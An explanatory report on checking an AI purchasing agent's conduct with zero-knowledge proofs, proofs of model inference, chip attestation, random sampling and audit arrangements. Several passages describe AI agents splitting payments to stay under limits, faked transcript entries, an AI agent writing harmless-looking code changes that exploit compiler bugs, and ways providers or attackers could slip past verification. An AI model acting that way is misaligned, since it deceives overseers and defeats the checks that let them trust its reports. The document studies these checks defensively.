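Soundness is a property of a mathematical design, and programmers can make mistakes when they implement it in software. Many proof systems express the statement as a circuit, a set of equations that the prover's secret data must satisfy. A circuit is under-constrained if an equation is missing. For example, if the hospital's software left out the check that each payment is between 0 and 65,535, the hospital could hide an overspend by inventing a negative payment. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (2025) explains that the verifier accepts such a proof because the data satisfies every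 equation in the circuit.

This weakness has been known for years. Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues surveyed vulnerabilities in proof systems in 2024, and later researchers cite the survey as evidence that people easily make mistakes when they write circuits by hand. Many developers have since moved to zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, which can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly without anyone writing a new circuit for each task. The hospital could use one to check its 1,200 actions. But a zkVM itself contains a very large circuit, and recent tests have found faults in several zkVMs.

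*Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them. One of the bugs earned a $50,000 reward, even though auditors had already examined the system. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 previously unknown bugs in six leading zkVMs, all of which the developers have fixed. Of 37 known bugs, the newer tool detected 25 and Arguzz detected five. Even the better tool missed 12, so a clean result from it is only modest reassurance.

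In one known bug, the circuit split a number into two parts and didn't check the size of one of them. A dishonest prover could therefore use a different number from the one in the program. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because an honest prover uses the right number and gets the right result.

In *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), the security firm OtterSec reports another kind of mistake, which it found in six systems. The prover in a one-file proof is supposed to calculate its own challenge by hashing everything that matters to the check, but each of these systems left something out of the hash, such as part of the public claim. A dishonest prover could calculate the challenge first and then choose the missing value to fit, which the hash is meant to prevent. OtterSec could "prove" mathematically impossible statements this way. The developers fixed all six systems between October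 2025 and March 2026, and each fix took a line or two.

OtterSec blames this partly on academic papers, which tend to describe a proof as a live conversation and leave programmers to work out what to hash. Modern systems also have many parts, and the programmers of each may assume that another part does the hashing. The hospital's simpler spending proof calculates its challenge the same way, so it could contain the same mistake.

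Faults also occur in the tools that turn a programmer's instructions into circuits. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs, seven of which could affect soundness, in four of these toolchains. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) describe a critical flaw that their company's AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, a zkVM. People checked the finding before reporting it. The flaw affected only programs that used this library, and the developers have fixed it.

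#### A flaw that lasted four years

Such a fault occurred in Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency. In Orchard, its most private part, zero-knowledge proofs show that a payment is valid without revealing the amount. On 29 May 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby, working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, found that the circuit behind these proofs let a prover put false values into one calculation and still pass the check. On a private test network, his program used the fault to create unlimited counterfeit money that nobody could detect.

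The flaw had been there since May 2022, and developers closed it within days of its discovery. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby say in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that cryptography alone can't establish whether anyone exploited it in those four years. They think exploitation is unlikely, because leading cryptographers had missed the flaw and few people had both the skill and the tools to find it. They have an interest in Zcash's reputation, but they tell users not to rely on their assessment. They propose moving all the money into a new pool and counting it as it leaves the old one, so any excess would show up.

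The hospital is better placed than Zcash here because it has a record of the payments behind its commitments. If someone discovers a fault in the spending proof next year, the hospital can open the commitments to an auditor, who can add up the 40 amounts by hand. This works only if the hospital has kept the record and the random numbers, so the grant should require it to keep both.

Criminals seem to have exploited at least one recent fault in a proof system. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, report that the payment company Payy lost about $1.9 million in September 2026 through a forged withdrawal. Payy had written its own circuit correctly, but the proof system it used had a bug. White's *Payy Network bridge fully drained of $1.8 million*, written before the company had disclosed the cause, gives a slightly lower figure.

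#### A correct proof of the wrong program

Tan and colleagues study a fault that can occur even if the zkVM is perfect. Programmers write in a language such as Rust, and a compiler translates the program into simple machine instructions. The proof covers those instructions, so if the compiler translates the program incorrectly, the hospital can produce a valid proof about a program that behaves differently from the one the programmers wrote.

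Of 88 known compiler bugs, 48 led to wrong output on one zkVM and 46 on another. These bugs seem to affect existing programs only rarely. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 real programs with both faulty and corrected compilers, and the results matched on every input they tried.

An attacker could, however, trigger a bug on purpose by contributing a harmless-looking change to a program. Tan and colleagues asked an AI agent to write such changes for 20 projects, for about $40 each, and it succeeded in 11. In one, a program that proves how someone edited a photo would have certified the original image as a darkened version. Reviewers could have read the change line by line and found nothing wrong, because the source code was correct.

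The funder therefore has to trust the people who built the proof system, the compiler and the checking program, and anyone who audited them. It can reduce this dependence by running two checking programs that different teams wrote, although a mistake in their shared design would make both fail. A simpler method also helps, because adding up 40 commitments takes far less code than a zkVM and leaves fewer places for mistakes.

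Some faults can stop an honest hospital from proving a true claim. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* describes a circuit that worked only when both inputs were 0 or 2. A hospital with such a circuit might be unable to prove that it kept to its budget even though it had. Of the 12 changes that the AI agent found for Tan and colleagues, 8 had this kind of effect. A missing proof is therefore a reason to investigate but not yet evidence of a breach. The parties should agree on another way for the hospital to show compliance if the software fails.

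### Questions that nobody asked

Even if the figures, the log, the wording and the software are all in order, a more general argument against relying on proofs remains:

1. A valid proof settles only the condition it is about.
2. The parties can agree only on conditions that someone has thought of.
3. Agents sometimes do things that matter to the funder and that nobody thought of in advance.
4. So the hospital can pass every agreed check in a month when its agent did something the funder would have objected to.

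The first premise follows from the definition of zero knowledge, because a proof that let the funder notice anything else would reveal more than the truth of its statement. The third premise is hard to deny after the Hugging Face investigation, in which the reviewers came across faked entries in the transcripts although none of their agreed questions was about the transcripts' accuracy. The twelve payments of €990 are a smaller example.

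The best reply to the second premise is that someone does have to think of the question, but can do so after the agent acts. If the hospital committed to its whole March record at the end of the month, it can't change that record later to suit the question. If the funder reads in June that agents at other hospitals have been splitting orders, it can ask for a proof that no supplier received more than three payments between €900 and €999 in March. The hospital can't produce a valid proof if the record contains twelve such payments to one supplier.

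This makes proof much more flexible, but the flexibility depends on what the hospital committed to. The hospital can't use commitments to 40 amounts to answer a question about dates or suppliers, so it should commit to the complete log even if the agreed conditions need only a small part of it. It must also keep the log for as long as the funder may want to ask about it, including sensitive data it might otherwise have deleted.

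The hospital must also be willing to answer later questions, but it has good reason to limit them, because an observer can use them to extract a figure bit by bit. As a sensible compromise, the grant could allow, say, five later questions a year and let the hospital object to any that would reveal a price or a diagnosis. If the hospital then refused a question about split orders, the funder could reasonably become suspicious.

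Past conduct doesn't become a breach because someone asks about it later. The hospital did not promise in March to avoid payments of €990, so the funder can't demand its money back on that ground. The funder can ask for an explanation, add a condition for next year, or decline to renew the grant.

The reply also does not explain where the funder gets its suspicions. In June it knew what to ask because someone had looked at other hospitals' records and noticed a pattern. The funder could check for more kinds of fraud by asking the hospital to run a fraud-detection program on the committed log and prove the result, but such a program finds only what it was written or trained to find. If every hospital sent only proofs and nobody ever read a log, the funder might never have learned about split orders.

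## Proving which model and software ran

The hospital's proofs cover payments and log entries. They don't show which language model chose the suppliers or which program passed its decisions to the bank. Whether a particular model produced an output is a separate question from whether the conduct was acceptable. A carefully tested model could still open a patient file, and a cheap substitute could meet all three conditions for the whole month.

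The funder may want evidence for the first claim anyway, because people learn much of what they know about an agent's likely behaviour from tests of its model. Suppose an outside evaluator found that the purchasing agent's model nearly always ignored instructions hidden in suppliers' quotes, and the funder awarded the grant partly for that reason. If the agent has run on another model since March, the evaluator's result no longer applies to it. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving that the running model is the one that was tested attracted considerable attention at the workshop, because it seems feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

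### How a model can change unnoticed

The hospital probably doesn't run the model itself. It sends text to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sends text back. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling its customers. It could switch to a smaller model at busy times, store the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its replies) with fewer digits, ignore the start of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. An attacker on the provider's servers could also alter the replies. In all these cases, the hospital would know as little as the funder.

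Sometimes the developer itself changes how a model behaves for certain users. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, discusses the system card that Anthropic published for its Fable model in June 2026. The card said that Fable's performance would silently drop if a classifier detected people using it to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service forbade. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about the model as served as seriously as their descriptions of how the model ought to behave. An evaluator who tested Fable only on ordinary tasks would not have set off the classifier, and so would not have discovered the degraded behaviour. A proof about the weights might not reveal it either, since a company can change a model's behaviour with hidden instructions without changing the weights.

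### How a proof of inference works

Inference is the calculation by which a trained model turns an input into a reply. A proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply:

1. The provider commits to the weights and publishes the commitment, which serves as a fingerprint of the model.
2. It runs the model on a customer's request and keeps the intermediate results.
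3. Its software expresses the calculation as equations that connect the weights, the request, the intermediate results and the reply.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and satisfy the equations, and sends the proof with the reply.
5. The customer's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the request and the reply.

An evaluator could ask for such a proof with every reply during its tests and publish the fingerprint along with the results. The funder would then know which fingerprint to look for in the hospital's proofs, and neither the evaluator nor the funder would need the weights.

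The difficulty is the size of the calculation. The spending proof adds 40 numbers, while a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Most of them belong to matrix multiplications, though, and it is much easier to check a matrix multiplication than to carry it out. Suppose the provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

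If we call these matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, the checker tests whether $A(Br) = Cr$ for a random column of numbers $r$, say 1 and 2. Here $Br$ is (17, 23), and multiplying that by $A$ gives (63, 143). $Cr$ is also (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, $Cr$ would have been (63, 145) and the claim would have failed. A wrong matrix passes only if the random numbers cancel the error, which practically never happens when they come from a large enough range.

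This check saves no work on matrices with two rows and columns, but with 5,000 rows and columns it takes 75 million individual multiplications, while the full multiplication takes 125 billion.

The customer can't run this check directly, because one of the matrices contains the provider's secret weights. Many proof systems therefore use a related method, the sum-check protocol. It uses a series of random challenges to reduce a claim about the whole multiplication to a claim about a single number calculated from the committed weights. The provider can prove that this number is correct without revealing the weights. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines the sum-check protocol with lookup arguments. These handle steps that don't reduce neatly to addition and multiplication, such as the exponential function a model uses to turn scores into probabilities. The software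 lists the permitted pairs of inputs and outputs in a table, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears there.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. FlashProve is a research prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from institutions including the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", as quoted in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

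The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, in this case about 17 billion weights. That helps explain why a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, is enough to produce the proofs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

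- The provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 then produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes.
- An ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one.

If each of the purchasing agent's 1,200 actions needed one request of the maximum size, a single H100 could generate proofs for the whole month in about three hours. The proofs would fill 22.5 gigabytes, and the funder's computer would take nearly six hours to check them one after another. One hospital could probably manage that. Attaching a proof to every reply for every customer would be much harder for a provider, because proving took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing.

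The team made this comparison with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, while it was processing prompts. A model reads a prompt many tokens at a time but writes its reply one token at a time, so writing usually takes more GPU time per token. The ratio would therefore probably be lower for an agent that writes a lot.

#### Earlier and competing systems

Even with this overhead, FlashProve far outperforms most earlier systems. The figures below for ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT come from Song, and those for DeepProve come from Gailly and colleagues. The VerInf figure is Anthropic's, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

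| System | Model | Reported time or speed |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81.3 million weights | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
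| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 tokens a second |

The last two rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same model. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve takes about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens. The other rows differ in both hardware and what the systems prove. Gailly and colleagues describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to particular parts of the calculation, although Song lists both as full proofs of inference. DeepProve covers every token of a reply, and its proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. It reaches 1,855 tokens a minute when several machines share the work.

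Other researchers divide the calculation into smaller pieces. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the model separately. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) introduces ZK-DeepSeek, a provable version of a DeepSeek model. ZK-DeepSeek relies on recursion, in which one proof shows that other proofs are valid, so the customer doesn't have to check them all.

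FlashProve's closest competitor on speed may be Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels these figures as alpha results on a single H100. The company says its system handles up to 16,000 tokens, far more than FlashProve, but it has not published its code. The system would be well worth testing if outsiders had access to it.

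#### What FlashProve doesn't cover

The limit of 1,024 tokens seriously restricts agents. It is around 750 words of English, which one supplier's quote could use up. A purchasing agent that reads three quotes and an order history before buying would exceed it.

The observer also has to see the request and the reply. FlashProve keeps the provider's weights secret, but the hospital's secrets are in the text it sends to the model. The hospital could check the proofs itself, but the funder could check them only if the hospital showed it the quotes, which the spending proof was designed to avoid. FlashProve is therefore better suited to customers checking a provider than to a funder checking a customer.

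Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that customers must get a model's fingerprint from a trusted party. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could publish the fingerprint of a cheap model under an expensive model's name and attach a valid proof to every reply. A check may also cover only part of a reply. FlashProve's main speed test checked one generated token per request, though the team found no measurable difference in speed when it checked all of them.

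A few limitations matter more to providers. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it doesn't hide a model's architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that how long a proof takes to produce might reveal something about the weights.

Claude, Anthropic's model, helped to optimise FlashProve. To guard against faults in the software, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean results cover a slow reference program that checks FlashProve's proofs. A faster checker, written in C++, agreed with it on every test proof, but nobody has shown that the two always agree. Help Net Security adds that the design exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by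 hand. After the faults in Zcash and elsewhere, these gaps are a reason for caution, although few proof systems come with as much formal checking.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single proof for an agent's whole transcript, including calls to tools that the provider runs, such as a web search. If the proof covered only the model, a provider could use the right model and still invent the search results. The hospital's bank is not one of the provider's tools, so a transcript proof would still leave the source gap open.

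### Why the calculation has to be repeatable

A proof of inference shows that the weights and the request lead to one particular reply. In ordinary language models, the same weights and request may not always lead to the same reply. These models use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

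Real computers keep more digits, but a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it handles at once, which can slightly change the sum. The difference is usually harmless, but when two possible next tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the reply. Many services also deliberately choose at random among the likely tokens because the text reads better.

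FlashProve avoids both problems by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, and a fixed rule for choosing tokens. Its proofs therefore cover an integer version of Maverick, which may not give the replies that customers would normally get. Ticong reports that the team scored 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point version, and none of them matched the integer model's highest-scoring choice at every token. Even an honest provider therefore couldn't prove those replies under the strict rule. To prove its replies, it would have to serve customers the integer version. FlashProve also has a looser rule that tolerates some deviation, but a reply that passes it could have come from somewhere else.

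Song considers this mismatch more fundamental than the cost. If an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof, its failures depend on hidden parts of the calculation, so an observer could learn something about those parts by counting the failures. The funder could similarly narrow down the hospital's total by seeing which statements the hospital could prove.

#### Checking random pieces

Song's alternative lets the provider run its model in the usual way and commit to the intermediate results. It then proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. Suppose at least half the work is bad. Each random piece then has at least a one-in-two chance of exposing it, so the provider gets past $k$ checks with probability at most

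$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

A provider that makes the random choices itself, by hashing its commitments, can retry in private. Song therefore allows for $2^{64}$ attempts and requires the chance that any of them succeeds to stay below $2^{-40}$, which takes at least 104 checks. The design uses 105 for each of three parts of the process, 315 in total.

The weakness is that, with these settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth requires 2,073 checks and increases the overhead more than sixfold. Song argues that realistic savings, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect most of the calculation at once, so the checks would catch them. That may be right for a provider that wants to save money, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who only needs to change one word in a payment order.

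Song tested a version with 153 checks and an outside source of randomness on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. A GPU needed about 450 seconds to prove one reply. Including preparation, the process took roughly 103 times as long as the reply itself, so Song suggests that providers commit to all their replies and prove 1% of them. A provider that substitutes the model in every reply would get through 500 replies with probability

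$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or less than one in a hundred. A provider that does it once escapes 99 times out of 100. This is the same reason the funder can't check condition (c) with a sample of the log. The work is also a preprint by one independent researcher, and parts of its security argument are unfinished, so the design is more convincing as a direction than as a tool.

### Attestation

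With attestation, nobody has to prove the calculation at all. A chip vouches for the software on a machine, and the observer infers that the software did what it was written to do. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a protected environment starts on the machine, the chip hashes the software that loads there. Engineers call the result a measurement.
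3. The observer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement.
4. The observer checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer and that the random number is its own, so that nobody can pass off last month's attestation as today's.
5. The observer compares the measurement with an expected value.

A measurement is meaningless unless someone has examined the software, computed its hash and published the result. If the source code is public, the funder can ask an expert to read and compile it. But two compilations of the same code can differ by a few bytes, and then their hashes don't match, so the developers have to make sure that everyone who compiles the program gets an identical file.

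A measurement of the program that runs a model doesn't automatically identify the model. The program has to hash the weights when it loads them and include that hash in what the chip signs. It can also create a signing key inside the protected environment and have the chip sign the public key. The program then signs every reply, so an observer can verify that it came from the attested software without a new signature from the chip each time.

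The attested software can use floating-point arithmetic and random choices as usual, since nobody needs to reproduce its results. An attestation can cover any program, so it could include the purchasing agent's logging software and the small program that blocks payments above the limit, as well as the model. Attestation could also help with the problem of the quotes, because the attested program could sign a statement that an approved model issued a certain payment order. The funder could then check that statement without reading the conversation behind the order.

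The protected mode also causes only a modest slowdown. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which it reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at a time and by 15.4% with one. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced research on such tools to protect both model weights and users' data.

#### What the observer has to trust

The observer must first trust the manufacturer, which could sign a certificate for a fake chip or design a chip badly. The observer must also trust that nobody has extracted the chip's private key, because anyone who has it can produce a valid signature on a measurement of software that never ran.

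Physical security matters because the party under scrutiny usually owns the building where the machine is kept. In 2025, researchers broke protections of this kind. A hospital is unlikely to tamper with a server to hide €8,000 of overspending, and if a cloud company runs the machine, the hospital may never have physical access to it. Tampering is a much more realistic threat when the parties are rival firms or states.

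Even on a sound chip, an attestation covers only the software that loaded. The measurement stays the same if that software has a bug or accepts outside instructions that change what it does. Song also objects that the method ties customers to particular chips, because the GPU protections don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Still, for a funder that needs an answer this year, attestation seems more practical for any agent whose conversations exceed 1,024 tokens. Proof of inference is preferable when the observer has good reason to distrust whoever controls the machine.

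### Running the model again, and statistical checks

Anyone who has the weights can check a reply by running the model again. The checker feeds in the request and the reply together and sees whether the model gives each token a high score, which takes far less time than generating the reply. TOPLOC, one of the methods that Song reviews, has the provider add 258 bytes of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The checker compares these with its own values, allowing for rounding. Another method, DiFR, can tell a model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight almost without error.

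These methods work well for open models. For a closed model, the customer doesn't have the weights or any hidden instructions the provider adds to the prompt, so someone with access would have to run the check on the customer's behalf. The customer could instead have several firms run the model and compare their answers. With a system called Verde, the result is right as long as at least one firm is honest, but the software that makes the firms' answers identical slowed the model down by 58% to 98% in one set of tests.

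Some methods are a compromise between repeating a run and fully proving it. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass developed CommitLLM, in which the provider of an open model commits to its calculations during normal service and answers an audit afterwards. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes checks that take much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. The checks build on techniques that let a provider compute on data it can't read, although these techniques add considerable computation themselves.

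A customer with no access at all can still test the replies by sending the service many questions and comparing the answers statistically with samples from the genuine model. Song notes that such tests fail if the provider substitutes the model in 20% of replies or fewer. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that they can also wrongly flag an honest provider, because the provider's hidden instructions can greatly change the style of the text. Agents are harder to test because many services discard the text when a model calls a tool and return only the action, such as a payment order. *AgentProv* therefore tests how the model chooses its tools.

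A passing statistical test is weak evidence about any single reply, whichever version of the test the customer uses. The four approaches differ most in whom they leave the observer dependent on:

| Method | Cost | What it reveals | Whom the observer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model again | Another pass through the model for each reply | Weights, full prompt and reply, to whoever runs the check | Whoever runs the check |
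| Statistical tests of replies | Many test questions, but no extra work on ordinary replies | Nothing beyond the service's normal replies | Whoever supplied the genuine samples |
| Attestation | About 3% to 15% of throughput on an H100 | The measurement of the software, but not the weights or the conversation | The chip's manufacturer, whoever guards the keys and the machine, and whoever reviewed the software |
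| Cryptographic proof (FlashProve) | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary prompt processing | The model's architecture, and the request and reply to whoever checks the proof, but not the weights | The cryptography, the authors of the checking program, and the source of the fingerprint |

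## Limited disclosure to auditors, regulators and evaluators

Besides sending the funder its whole log or only proofs, the hospital can show part of the log, or show it to a few people under restrictions. Most financial audits rely on such limited disclosure, and in 2026 lawmakers and AI companies adopted several versions of it for AI systems. The hospital can restrict who sees the log, how much of it they see, when they see it, and what they can take away. Real arrangements usually combine several of these.

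### How the restrictions work

To limit who sees the log, the hospital can show it to a sworn auditor, who reads all of it but gives the funder only a verdict. The auditor has no use for the price of surgical gloves, and would risk a lawsuit and the loss of a licence by leaking a quote. The auditor might also notice the twelve payments of €990. The weak point is the conflict of interest that the auditor's fee can create. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) points out that auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. The hospital and the funder could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor together and splitting the fee.

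Redaction limits how much the observer sees. It conflicts with an ordinary hash chain, because the funder can't recompute the hash of an entry if part of the entry is missing. The hospital can avoid this by committing to each part of an entry separately and chaining the commitments:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, C_{\text{supplier}} \,\|\, C_{\text{amount}} \,\|\, C_{\text{text}})$$

To redact a supplier's name, the hospital withholds the name and its random number but still sends $C_{\text{supplier}}$. The funder can then check the whole chain and confirm that the hospital hasn't changed the hidden name since the month closed, but it can't tell whether the hospital had a good reason to hide it. A court could look into that later by ordering the hospital to open that one commitment.

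The hospital can also delay disclosure until an agreed event, such as a failed proof or a complaint from a nurse. A commitment alone isn't enough for this, because the hospital could still delete the log or refuse to open it. It could instead give the funder an encrypted copy of the log and give a notary the key, so that neither can read the log alone. After the agreed event, the notary releases the key, and the funder compares the decrypted log with the commitment. If the hospital encrypted nonsense instead of the log, the comparison fails, which the grant terms can define as a breach. The notary has to judge whether the event occurred, so a careless notary could expose the log over a trivial complaint.

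To limit what the funder takes away, the hospital can let it analyse the log in a sealed computing environment that releases only the result. The funder could send in an AI agent, as in the proposal for selling inventions, but an ordinary program is easier to control, because both sides can read it first and check that its "result" isn't a copy of the log. A sealed environment can also protect the observer's secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see an outside evaluator's test prompts. A developer that knew the prompts could train its model to pass. In their account of the pilot, Google DeepMind researchers expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies.

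Evaluators can also examine records in the developer's offices. An embedded evaluator works on the developer's computers and must follow the developer's redaction rules before publishing anything.

### Opening entries at random

If the funder doesn't need to see every entry, it can inspect a random sample:

1. When the month closes, the hospital commits to each of the 1,200 entries separately, arranges the commitments in a Merkle tree and sends the funder the final hash.
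2. The hospital and the funder draw 100 entry numbers at random.
3. The hospital opens those 100 entries. With each, it sends the random number that hid it and the 11 hashes that connect it to the final hash.
4. The funder checks the hashes and reads the entries.

Suppose 12 of the 1,200 entries break a rule. The first of them stays closed with probability 1,100/1,200. If it does, 1,099 of the remaining 1,199 places are closed ones, and so on. The probability that the sample misses all 12 is therefore

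$$\frac{1100}{1200} \times \frac{1099}{1199} \times \dots \times \frac{1089}{1189} \approx 0.35.$$

If the funder opens 300 entries, the same calculation starts with 900/1,200 and gives about 0.03. The funder would almost always catch the hospital, but would have to read a quarter of the log.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare breaches. If the agent opened a single patient file, a sample of 100 entries would miss it 92% of the time, and the funder would have to open 1,140 entries for a 95% chance of finding it. Sampling is also poor at revealing patterns. One payment of €990 looks harmless, and the funder might need to see three of the twelve payments before suspecting anything, but a sample of 100 entries includes three or more only about 7% of the time.

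The hospital must commit before anyone chooses the sample. If it learned the 100 numbers first, it could rewrite any of those entries that broke a rule and then commit to the altered log, and all the hashes would match. Neither side should control the choice, because the hospital would avoid the bad entries and the funder might pick the quotes it wanted to read. Each side can instead commit to a secret number, and once both have committed, they reveal the numbers and use the sum to draw the sample. The hospital shouldn't derive the sample from a hash of its own commitments, because it could redo its commitments in private until the sample missed all 12 bad entries, which would take about three attempts on average.

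If the hospital claims to have lost one of the chosen entries, the funder should count that as a breach. Otherwise, the hospital could avoid showing any entry by claiming to have lost it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act limits disclosure mainly by restricting who can see a system's logs. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for loans, to generate logs automatically. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A national authority can demand the developer's logs if it gives reasons, but the Act gives the public no right to see them. Authorities may request only data they strictly need and must protect trade secrets. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

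Under these rules, the state, not the operator, chooses the observer, and the law binds state officials to confidentiality. A purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, however, so the funder's conditions would still depend on the grant agreement.

Since August 2026, the Act has also allowed the European Commission to request documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and to fine those that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the documents don't settle whether a developer complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer still selects and assembles the documents, so the threat of a fine has to help deter omissions and alterations, which a commitment makes detectable in the hospital's log.

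According to MINT Research, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the law will require companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from auditors they choose, and to publish summaries. The auditors will see more than the public, which will have to judge each audit from its summary. AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, supported the law. AVERI's founding framework, which has 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance and argues that an audit is credible only if the auditor has deep, secure access to non-public information.

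At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its controls and monitoring work as intended. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor's reports go to an independent committee of the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. A company can therefore keep its promise with either a demanding or a lenient auditor, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which it has chosen.

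### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further than the accord. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, which gives six METR employees offices, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can insist on redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

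Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. Anthropic withholds the architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify this. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner.

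Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, since Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation contract if it published something damaging.

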